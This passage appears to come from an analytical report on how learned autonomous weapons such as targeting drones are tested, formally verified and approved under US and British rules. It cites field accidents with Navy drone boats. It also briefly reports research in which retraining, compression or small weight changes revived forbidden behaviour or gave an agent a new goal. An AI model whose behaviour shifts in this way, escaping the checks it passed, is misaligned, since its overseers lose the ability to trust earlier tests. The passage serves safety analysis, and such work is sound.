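Ignorance works better when it concerns a type of target. A weapon that homes in on radar signals won't attack a truck that doesn't emit any. A drone's makers could train its detector only on vehicle types that their own side doesn't use. Suppose a drone that can attack every type destroys 40 hostile vehicles per mission, and a share s of the hostile vehicles belong to types that both sides use. The restricted drone would destroy about 40s fewer, so if δ is 4, s can be at most 10 per cent. This method might suit a war between armies with very different equipment, but not one in which both drive the same tanks or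 use captured ones.

Leaving a type of tank out of the training data does not reliably prevent a detector from recognising it. The detector may give that tank a high score because it resembles one it has learned, and it will learn the omitted type if a unit later adds pictures of captured ones to the training data.

Engineers could also put movement and attack in separate modules. One network flies to whatever coordinates it receives, and another component chooses them. The flying network then has no learned tendency to attack friendly or hostile trucks that retraining could revive, and engineers can adapt it to new winds or a new airframe without changing how targets are chosen. If a fault returns after a change to the detector, they know to look for it in the component that chooses targets.

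Engineers have to build in this division from the start. The parts of OpenVLA had learned to work together. Ranjan and Polyzou found that editing all three parts left a violation rate of 5 per cent, while editing only the language part left 8 per cent and editing only the part that links images to words left 15 per cent.

Separating the flying and target-selection modules makes it easier to retrain the drone's flying without reviving an old fault, but the weapon can still attack its own side. If the flying network receives the wrong coordinates, it will hit a friendly truck as accurately as a hostile one. Preventing this depends on the component that chooses the target and on the information it has about whose truck it is.

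## What tests and formal proofs can establish

Testers still have to measure how often the drone attacks its own side, whatever engineers change in the network or add around it. If it does so in one mission in ten, a week on a test range will reveal the problem. But when the limit is one mission in 10,000, even a drone that attacks its own side ten times as often as allowed will pass an average of 999 tests out of 1,000. Testers therefore need to know how many passed tests are enough to show that a drone meets the limit.

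### How many clean trials are enough

Call p the chance that the drone attacks a friendly vehicle in an engagement that gives it the opportunity. If n engagements are independent of one another, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5 per cent fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

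p ≈ 3/n

A higher p would make a clean record even less likely, so testers can reject higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 engagements without a failure. The drone's ε of one mission in 1,000 takes about 3,000 missions. (For 1,000 clean trials, the formula gives 0.30 per cent. The 0.37 per cent mentioned earlier comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly stricter.)

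If testers want to allow one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is np ≈ 4.74, or about 47,000 engagements for the same limit. The same method gives the other rows:

| Failures seen | Trials to support 1 in 1,000 | Trials to support 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

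Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 30,000 trials but extend the test to 47,000 after a failure, a drone exactly at the limit will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Many good weapons fail under the strictest row. A drone with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. With 47,000 trials and one failure allowed, its chance of rejection falls to 8 per cent.

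Published test records are far smaller than this. TechRadar describes a single successful strike by ALMA in Sweden. With n = 1, the exact formula gives p = 0.95, so one success is compatible with a weapon that fails 19 times in 20. The strike is even weaker evidence about fratricide, because no account mentions a friendly vehicle in the area, and a mission without one doesn't test whether the weapon would attack it.

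Longer tests help only a little. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that a US Navy drone boat, the T38 Devil Ray, operated for 192 hours off California without an escort. Even if every hour counted as an independent trial and nothing went wrong, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 64 hours.

Some test records don't support any bound on the failure rate. After reports of crashes by the Altius drone, its maker, the American company Anduril, called them "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that the drone had logged more than 2,000 hours. It gave no success rate, as DroneXL (2025) points out. Without the number of failures, readers can't tell which row of the table applies.

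### Trials that share a cause

The formula assumes that each trial is a fresh draw. Suppose testers fly 333 missions with 90 friendly vehicles in each and count about 30,000 opportunities to fail. If most errors come from a particular paint scheme or angle of the sun, the vehicles in a mission will tend to be safe together or in danger together. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this by dividing the count by

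1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the size of each group, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 90 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 9.9, so the 30,000 opportunities are equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones and support a rate of only 1 in 1,000. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 333, one for each mission.

Copies of the same network create a larger problem of this kind because they can all fail at once. Suppose a force sends out 1,000 drones per operation, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly vehicle. If the failures are independent, about one operation in ten will include such an attack, and almost always only one. But if the cause is a kind of haze that is present in one operation in 10,000 and affects every copy, all 1,000 drones will attack their own side in that operation. The average number of attacks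 is the same in both cases, but a force can recover more easily from occasional single losses than from a thousand at once.

Tests are also much less likely to reveal the shared fault. If testers fly 1,000 copies a day for 30 days, they collect 30,000 results but sample only 30 days' weather. The chance that any of those days has the haze is 0.3 per cent. For this fault n is 30, so a clean record supports only an upper limit of about 1 in 10 days on how often the fault would appear.

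In May 2025, the US Navy had a mild example of one fault stopping several boats at once. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal report, says that thirty boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews towed boats to shore until nine the next morning. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the configuration. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports Anduril's statement that "several" boats needed towing and that it later fixed the software fault. Nobody has blamed a learned network for this, and idling is a fairly safe way to fail. Still, testing a single boat many times under a different configuration wouldn't have revealed the fault.

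### Test conditions, enemies and new versions

A test result can also be accurate for the test conditions but not for the conditions of use. Suppose the drone attacks friendly vehicles only when mud hides their markings, and then does so in 5 per cent of missions. If one test mission in 1,000 involves mud, the average rate in testing is 1 in 20,000, which meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the war moves to a region where one mission in five involves mud, the rate rises to 1 in 100.

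According to Chomsky, Anduril says that electronic warfare early in the war in Ukraine left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent, and that its own Altius and Ghost drones struggled there too. The company kept engineers in the country and substantially redesigned Ghost. Operators could see this loss of capability for themselves, but they might take months to notice a rise in attacks on friendly vehicles from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100.

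Because R* refers to the worst context, testers can't rely on an average across contexts. If they identify 20 contexts that matter, each needs its own 3,000 clean missions to support the ε of 0.001, or 60,000 in all. The results also apply to only one version of the network. In the earlier example, 20 units that adapted their drones every week produced 1,040 networks a year. Testing each network 3,000 times in just one context would take about 3.1 million missions a year.

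How often a failure occurs by chance is irrelevant if an enemy can cause it deliberately. Suppose a camouflage pattern makes the drone attack its own side, and the pattern appears by chance once in a million missions. 30,000 random trials would have a 3 per cent chance of including it, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can produce it in every mission. More random trials would hardly help, as with the Go program KataGo.

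### Simulated missions and directed search

Simulation makes it practical to test a large number of missions. If each mission lasts 20 minutes, one drone would need 10,000 hours, or more than a year of nonstop flying, to complete 30,000 of them. A thousand processors simulating missions in real time would finish in ten hours.

A simulator also lets testers concentrate on dangerous conditions and correct for this afterwards. Suppose mud covers the markings in 1 per cent of real missions, and the drone attacks a friendly vehicle in 1 per cent of those. Ten thousand ordinary missions would produce one such attack on average, too few to learn much from. If testers put mud in half the missions instead, they would see about 50 attacks. Mud is 50 times as common in the test as in reality, so each attack counts as 0.02 of an attack, and the estimated rate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000. This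 method, called importance sampling, works if testers know how often mud occurs and that mud is the condition to vary.

Testers who don't know what to vary can cover combinations of conditions systematically. Xiang and colleagues describe Sim-ATAV, a framework that looks for failures of self-driving vehicles in simulation. It tests the whole vehicle in motion, whereas most methods test only the learned component, and it chooses tests with covering arrays. For example, four conditions (light, ground, weather and viewing angle) with three settings each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of settings from different conditions. For any three of the conditions, though, those nine tests include only 9 of the 27 combinations, so they could easily miss a failure that needs dusk, snow and a view from behind.

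Adaptive stress testing searches for such combinations automatically. Researchers first applied it to collision-avoidance software for aircraft. A second learning program controls whatever chance would normally decide in the simulator, such as gusts, sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles. It looks for the most probable series of disturbances, d₁, d₂ and so on, that ends in a failure:

maximise Σ log P(dₜ), provided that the drone attacks a friendly vehicle

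The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so the program can score each step separately. Suppose an attack requires mud on the markings, a late position report and a column that turns towards the drone, each with a chance of 1 in 100. All three would occur together in about one in a million random missions. The search program also receives partial credit when the detector's hostile score rises, so it can find the mud first and keep it while trying other disturbances.

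If the search finds a failure, engineers can replay it, estimate how likely it is and correct the cause. They learn much less if it finds nothing, because the search program may be poor at finding failures. Its attempts also aren't random draws from real missions, so testers can't use the number of attempts as n in 3/n.

All these results concern the simulator. Let g be the share of real missions that the simulator gets wrong in some way that might affect the outcome. Then

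R_real ≤ R_sim + g

A million clean simulated missions show, with 95 per cent confidence, that R_sim is at most 3 in a million. If g is 1 in 100, though, the upper limit for real missions is still about 1 in 100. That limit is pessimistic, because most simulator errors wouldn't lead to an attack on a friendly vehicle. But to show by random sampling that g is below 1 in 10,000, testers would have to compare 30,000 real missions with their simulated versions and find no important difference, and the simulator was meant to spare them that much flying.

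Even simple physical quantities can differ between simulation and flight, as the X-62A showed when it slightly exceeded its 4 g limit. It is much harder to model how a muddy truck looks through a cheap camera than how a jet responds. Testers still need a test range, but they can use simulation to choose what to test there, such as whether an unarmed drone correctly handles a mud-covered truck that drives towards it while its position report is delayed.

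### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification replaces trials with an argument that covers every case in a set. Engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program tries to prove that

f(x) is in Y for every x in X

where f is the network. A very small network shows how this works. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and two units that compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Its output is y = a + b, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so a first estimate allows y to reach 2, and the proof fails. The program then splits the inputs. If x is negative, a is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is positive, b is 0 and y is again at most 1. Two cases cover every possible input, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever test.

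Each unit of this type can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The skill in building these tools is in ruling out most cases without examining them.

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An experimental version uses small networks that take five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, and score five options, from no action to a hard turn. In 2017, researchers proved statements about these networks, such as that the score for "no action" stays within a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Engineers can write such a statement because distance and speed are inputs with units. But the statement covers only the advice at one moment. Proving that two aircraft never collide also requires a model of how they move.

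Researchers compare their tools every year on standard problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered and one withdrew. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. These are some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Input values |
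| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Collins Aerospace benchmark | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

YOLOv8 Nano, the detector on one of Scaleout's drones, has about 3 million parameters, so size alone no longer rules out formal proofs about a small detector. Scout AI's demonstration used a 100-billion-parameter planner, which is more than 700 times as large as the biggest network in the table.

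A network can be included in the competition without anyone having proved much about it. In some of the VGGNet16 problems, only a single pixel could vary. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. That benchmark used two shallow, narrow transformers so that verification tools could handle them, and they classified only about 60 and 62 per cent of unaltered images correctly. A drone with such a detector would probably fail the condition on δ, regardless of ε.

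One competing tool, NNV, also offers a method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. These guarantees depend on sampled data, so it again matters whether the samples resemble combat.

### "Friendly" has no definition in pixels

To prove that the drone never attacks a friendly vehicle, engineers would need X to be the set of all camera images that show a friendly vehicle, and nobody can write that set down. "More than 10 kilometres away" is a condition on one number, but whether a vehicle is friendly depends on who is in it. If both armies drive the same model of tank, the same image can show a friendly tank or an enemy one, so a network proven never to attack friendly tanks would also have to spare enemy tanks that look the same.

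Engineers can start from photographs with known labels and prove that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't change the network's decision. If they do this for 10,000 photographs on which the drone holds fire, they have proved that it also holds fire on nearly identical images. But when a truck turns by a few degrees, many pixels change by much more than 1/255, and the proofs don't cover the new image.

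A more promising approach is to specify the scene instead of the pixels. One benchmark included by Kaulen and colleagues uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Researchers joined it to a second network that generates those images. The combined network takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing everything else in the environment. Tools can then check the steering for every position in a range. Engineers could do the same for the drone with a generator that produces images of friendly trucks from any angle, under any amount of mud. The proof would cover every image the generator can produce, but it would still have a simulation gap, because it would not cover things the generator cannot produce, such as an unfamiliar camouflage net.

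Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of such results: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A verified system can still do harm if an assumption is false or if the requirement poorly describes what people wanted. No proof can rule out the second problem, since "desirable" has no formal definition to check the requirement against. They also suggest making proofs more practical by verifying that a system acts correctly given the information it has. For the drone, engineers could prove that it never attacks within a set distance of any position on its list of friendly units. People would still have to judge whether the list is complete.

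"Never release outside this box" is much easier. Suppose the release mechanism works only if two signals are on:

release = request AND inside

The network controls the request, and a simple circuit controls the "inside" signal by comparing the drone's coordinates with the edges of the box. When "inside" is off, the weapon stays in place whether the request is on or off. The proof requires nothing more, so it holds for a network of any size, including one an enemy has tampered with. The underlying software can be sound too. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof against crashes and unsafe operations.

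The assumptions are few enough to check one by one. The network must have no other way to trigger a release, and the coordinates must be right. Suppose the circuit keeps a margin of 100 metres inside the edge. If an enemy's false satellite signals shift the drone's estimated position by 500 metres, the drone could release a weapon 400 metres outside the box while still obeying the rule.

Dividing a system this way can also reduce the number of trials needed. In the earlier example, the network errs in one mission in 100 and the guard behind which it operates fails in one in 1,000, giving a combined rate of 1 in 100,000. Supporting that rate directly would take 300,000 trials without a failure, while testing the parts separately takes about 300 trials for the network and 3,000 for the guard. The saving depends entirely on the two failures being independent. They might not be, because jamming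 that corrupts the guard's position reports might also deprive the network of information it needs. Testers would have to put both through the same jamming to find out whether they fail together.

### What went wrong in field trials

Field trials are too few to measure a rare fault, but they are good at exposing common ones, especially where equipment from different makers has to work together. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), which reproduces a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes an example, the capsizing that Hehir cites as a loss of human control. On June 23, 2025, support boats were towing uncrewed Navy boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California, with the uncrewed boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. Then the autonomy mode came on in a boat running L3Harris software. The software had to keep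 80 metres from every other object, and the boat was still on its towline. It sped up, slowed down and swerved across the towboat's path until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The uncrewed boat then turned towards him, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his own boat between them, and a third pulled the man out.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock. In its first statement, the Navy also blamed an "inadvertent command" that started the engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Engineers then added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

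Earlier tests could probably have caught this. A list of conditions that included "under tow" and "autonomy on" would have revealed the dangerous combination, which testers could have tried with an empty towboat. A proof that autonomy can't start while the lock is set might have been correct and still not have ruled out the accident, because a remote message could remove the lock. The boat may even have swerved because it was following its 80-metre distance rule, which it couldn't satisfy while tied to another boat.

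The next month, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials looked for the software problem, a second drone boat hit it at speed, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. In video of the collision, the second boat appears to continue on its course (The Maritime Executive, 2025). The boats were made by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters, citing a person with direct knowledge, attributes both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

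There is no published explanation of why the second boat didn't turn. A stationary boat in the path of a moving one is an obvious scenario that any reasonable simulator can produce. But if each company tests its own part and assumes that the other's messages arrive, both parts can pass and the combination can still fail. Joint tests with deliberately lost or delayed messages would have had a better chance of revealing the problem.

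According to Anduril, routine checks at a separate site before an Altius trial found a software problem that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The company paused the demonstration and flew two days later. Other faults appeared only in flight. One Altius fell from 2.4 kilometres over Eglin, an Air Force base in Florida, and another spiralled into the ground. Anduril argues that such failures are a normal part of development. That is a fair argument if the company also counts the failures.

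A larger aircraft, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off on April 6, 2026, less than eight months after the type's first flight. General Atomics is developing this uncrewed jet to fly alongside crewed fighters. Ryan, in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, reports that the company traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design for this prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, though neither account describes it as learned. Simulated take-offs over the full range of weights might have revealed the error, unless the simulator took its weight and balance from the same faulty calculation. The company changed the software. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reports that the type has since launched an air-to-air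 missile from its internal bay.

The combat record is harder to use. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back* reports an expert's view that the Zaporizhzhia strike in July 2026 was the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting killing civilians. The drone missed the object it had selected, but the published accounts don't establish whether its navigation, steering or recognition failed, so outsiders can't tell which test would have helped. A former Ukrainian defence minister says that Ukraine's own tests of fully autonomous systems in occupied Crimea killed no civilians, but he doesn't say how many tests there were, so his claim can't be used to estimate a rate of civilian deaths.

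None of these investigations found a learned policy at fault, and none of the trials was designed to test whether a weapon would spare a friendly vehicle. Manson writes that in mid-2025 the programme's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Navy drove a boat of the type that had capsized the towboat into a decommissioned warship, and that its warhead worked as designed. A larger Saronic boat had made its first attack in combat several days earlier. The warship was an empty hulk, and a single hit on it, like ALMA's single strike, is compatible with a 95 per cent failure rate.

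## What approval rules require and how they are applied

Someone has to approve a weapon before it enters service, based on the evidence available at the time. In the United States, the main rules for that decision are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

### Directive 3000.09

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular group can be one formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A drone that searches among 100 vehicles and attacks those it classifies as hostile is therefore autonomous, even if a commander chose the area and the types of vehicle.

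Three senior officials have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before fielding. Some weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles don't need these approvals, as long as an operator supervises them and they aim at objects rather than people. The Patriot missile system would probably be exempt, although it killed three friendly aviators in 2003. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Weapons that are exempt or receive a waiver still have to meet the separate requirement for realistic testing.

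The officials must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has to approve each attack, so a commander could exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area and the time limit. The Pentagon describes its own practice as stricter than the directive requires. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, includes an official's statement that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The same report quotes a statement in targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which the directive would also allow.

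The directive counts fratricide as an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders didn't intend to target. Developers must reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon that never attacks anything doesn't satisfy the requirement. The requirement states the two conditions for separation in words, where ε is the acceptable level of unintended engagements and δ is the tolerable loss of performance. The directive gives no number for either, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the numbers are supposed to come from outside the directive.

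For the drone, the available evidence meets some of the requirements much better than others:

| What officials must verify | Evidence available for the drone |
| --- | --- |
| Attacks stay within the intended area and time | Strong, because engineers can prove a simple release circuit correct |
| Commanders can exercise appropriate judgment | Good before launch, poor afterwards if jamming cuts the link |
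| Engineers can reprogram the system quickly to correct a fault | Good, but every correction creates a new network |
| The design accounts for risks to non-targets | Partial, because it depends on recognition and position reports |
| The chance of unintended engagements is acceptably low | Weak, because a limit of one mission in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean missions in each context |
| The system works against an enemy who adapts | Weak, because even defended Go programs lost to new attackers |

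The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence", another term it does not quantify. One official might accept evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 and another might insist on 1 in 10,000, and both would be following the directive.

### Changes after testing

Any change to a weapon after its initial operational testing must go through "appropriate" further testing to check that critical safety features still work. Testers look for new operating states and for changes in how the system moves between states, either of which may lead to a new test of the whole weapon. This works for conventional software, where a new autonomous mode would appear on a list of states. But a retrained drone may have the same states as before (search, approach, attack, break off) and still attack a friendly column that the old version would not have attacked.

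A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The number of reviews therefore depends on how that approval is worded. If 20 units each retrain their drones every week, they will need 1,040 new reviews a year under an approval that covers one set of weights, but may need none under one that covers "a detector that units may retrain".

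The directive also requires a demonstration, before the weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible because some faults will only appear in use. But the same ability would let a force replace a tested network with an untested one just as quickly.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dates the memorandum to June 5, so the deadline was September 3. As of early December, no updated text appears to be public. The Pentagon may have completed an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but the 2023 version is the best guide to the rules until a new one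 is published.

The memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI. These could supply some of the missing numbers, but other officials review them before publication, and some may stay classified. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. For learned weapons, the most useful update would be a rule on which version of a network an approval covers.

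One clause of NSPM-11 comes close to such a rule. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from quietly installing a retrained detector on the drone, but it wouldn't restrain a military unit that retrained the detector on its own.

### A bill to put the rules into law

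Senators Coons and Reed have proposed turning much of the directive into law. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the under secretary for research and engineering to verify an autonomous weapon before prototyping and again before fielding. That would give one official most of the authority that the directive divides among several. A law would also be harder to undo than the directive, which a defence secretary can replace. The text that Coons published leaves the bill number and committee blank, so it shows no progress beyond introduction.

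Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". Over three years, the 20 units would produce 3,120 networks. If "similar" means that the networks share a design and have nearly the same weights, practically all of them would qualify. That would be a poor test, because in the Craftax experiment, changing at most 1 per cent of an agent's weights was enough to make it pursue something new. A better test would compare what the variants do when they meet friendly vehicles.

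The bill would also require personnel to monitor deployed weapons consistently and be able to switch them off. A drone that works without a link can't meet this requirement, but after a review the defence secretary could approve a weapon without continuous supervision if it was safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any of them could block the approval by objecting within 30 days.

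Comparing a weapon with its real alternatives is a fair standard, but it requires a lot of data. Suppose the supervised drone attacks a friendly vehicle in one mission in 1,000 and the unsupervised drone does so in one in 2,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need about 37,000 missions with each drone. They would probably have to use simulation, and the comparison would then depend on the simulator being equally accurate for both drones.

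### How the Pentagon applies its guidance

Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI, which includes a 2022 plan of 64 tasks. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the tasks were still incomplete in April 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the guidance in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 military uses of AI reported by February, many of them unrelated to weapons.

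GAO also surveyed officials on ten projects, some of which identify battlefield targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the guidance, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

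The six answers about risks are reassuring if anything, because a team that has looked for risks should find some. The three answers about monitoring are more worrying, since the directive requires a monitoring plan before a weapon enters service. But some projects were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and ten selected projects can't represent the other 368. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the guidance is a memo, not a formal instruction. The survey is therefore evidence that preparation is uneven, but it doesn't show that weapons in the field are unsafe.

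The division that helps projects follow the guidance had filled three of its ten positions by February, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council where the services could compare problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on the vacancies and the council's lapse in meetings but hadn't carried them out by October 22.

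A separate office handles operational testing, and it has shrunk too. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. It mainly oversees tests that the services carry out. But if it had to consider every retrained version of just one drone, at 1,040 networks a year, each staff member would have about 23 to consider. Under the Senate bill, the office would also have to ensure that every covered weapon works against an enemy who adapts.

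### The case for speed

Hegseth defends a faster process openly. In January he said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ. Slow approval can certainly cost lives. If a weapon would save L lives a month and further testing takes T months, the delay costs LT lives. If the testing has a probability p of finding a fault that would otherwise kill K people, it saves pK. On this simple account, testing is worth the wait only when

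pK > LT

Suppose a counter-drone gun would save two lives a month at a base under attack, and another six months of tests have a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that would kill 20 people. Waiting for the tests would lose 12 lives and save an average of 2, so the base should have the gun now. Now suppose an attack drone would also save two lives a month, but the tests have the same chance of finding a fault shared by 1,000 copies that could kill 500 friendly soldiers in the first advance. Waiting would then lose 12 lives and save an average of 50.

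Hegseth's memo of September 28, 2026 concerns counter-drone weapons. There is often a good argument for approving these quickly, because the threat is immediate and the target usually has nobody aboard. ExecutiveGov reports that services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk". Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days. If tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim approvals while they finish the paperwork. An interim approval makes most sense for a small number of weapons, because the services can then find a fault before the whole force depends on them.

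The memo also changes what an official risks by refusing approval. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". ExecutiveGov adds that a refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. It is reasonable to make officials justify delay, but a cautious official will have to account for attacks that the weapon might have stopped, while one who approves a faulty weapon may not have to explain that decision until the weapon fails.

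Similar pressure is building for attack drones. Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 1, 2027 as the target for initial operations. The planners want Congress to grant the command its own acquisition powers, but note that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't. The deadlines Vincent lists concern guidance, careers, legislation and the choice of a commander. None concerns testing, though a one-page memo about setting up a headquarters may not be where a test plan would appear.

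### When retraining is a material change

The counter-drone memo requires a new review only if a change creates new risk. The memo doesn't apply to a drone that attacks trucks, but this rule would be tempting for any weapon that changes often. For a learned weapon the rule is circular, because officials can't know whether retraining has created new risk without testing the retrained network. They can't judge the risk from the amount of new data either, since even seemingly harmless retraining can bring back behaviour that engineers thought they had removed.

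Under a workable rule, any change to the weights of a network that helps choose targets would count as material until tests show otherwise. Compression should count too, because it raised the rate of forbidden behaviour in Ranjan and Polyzou's robot models. Engineers could retrain a separate flight-control network under a lighter procedure, as long as the network receives its coordinates from an unchanged component and an independent circuit still controls weapon release.

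Testing each new network under such a rule needn't take months. Suppose a network has to fly 6,300 simulated missions in each of 20 contexts, with no more than two attacks on friendly vehicles per context. Passing would support the limit of one in 1,000 in every context. A network with a true rate of one in 100,000 would be wrongly rejected less than once in 1,000 tests. At 20 minutes each, the 126,000 missions take 42,000 hours of simulated flight. Testing 20 new networks every week would keep about 5,000 processors busy if each ran one mission at a time in real time. A large armed force can afford that many processors, and the results could be ready before the unit's next operation.

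The amount of computing required isn't a good reason to skip the test. The bigger problem is that the simulator may not include the situation that causes the fault. A unit that retrained its detector for snow should therefore also fly unarmed drones past its own trucks in snow. Three hundred encounters without an error would be evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

Moving a weapon to a new location can be a material change even when its software stays the same. Under the September memo, officials must use another service's test results to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. But two bases may face the same enemy drones while flying very different numbers of their own. In the earlier example, reversing the mix of friendly and hostile vehicles made each attack about 74 times as likely to hit a friendly one. Officials can reasonably reuse another base's measured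 error rates if the conditions match, but they need to recalculate the risk for the mix of vehicles at their own base.

### Britain and civil aviation

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They cover an AI system throughout its life and make named senior officers responsible for it. Like the American directive, they mainly specify who must assess the risks and when, and leave officials to set the acceptable failure rate for each system. This gives officials flexibility, but an outsider can't tell from the rules how safe an approved weapon is.

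For large passenger aircraft, civil aviation regulators expect a failure that would cause a catastrophe to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can demonstrate that by flying, since it would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Manufacturers instead combine independent backup systems with detailed checks on each part. For conventional software, they trace each requirement to the code that carries it out.

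A network's weights don't correspond to requirements in this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning therefore focuses more on the training data and on a defined set of operating conditions. It covers networks whose training has stopped before approval. A weapons authority could likewise require that training stop before approval and that operating conditions be defined. The billion-hour standard would be of little use for a cheap munition, but aviation engineers' practice of setting a numerical target before deciding what evidence to collect would work well for weapons too.

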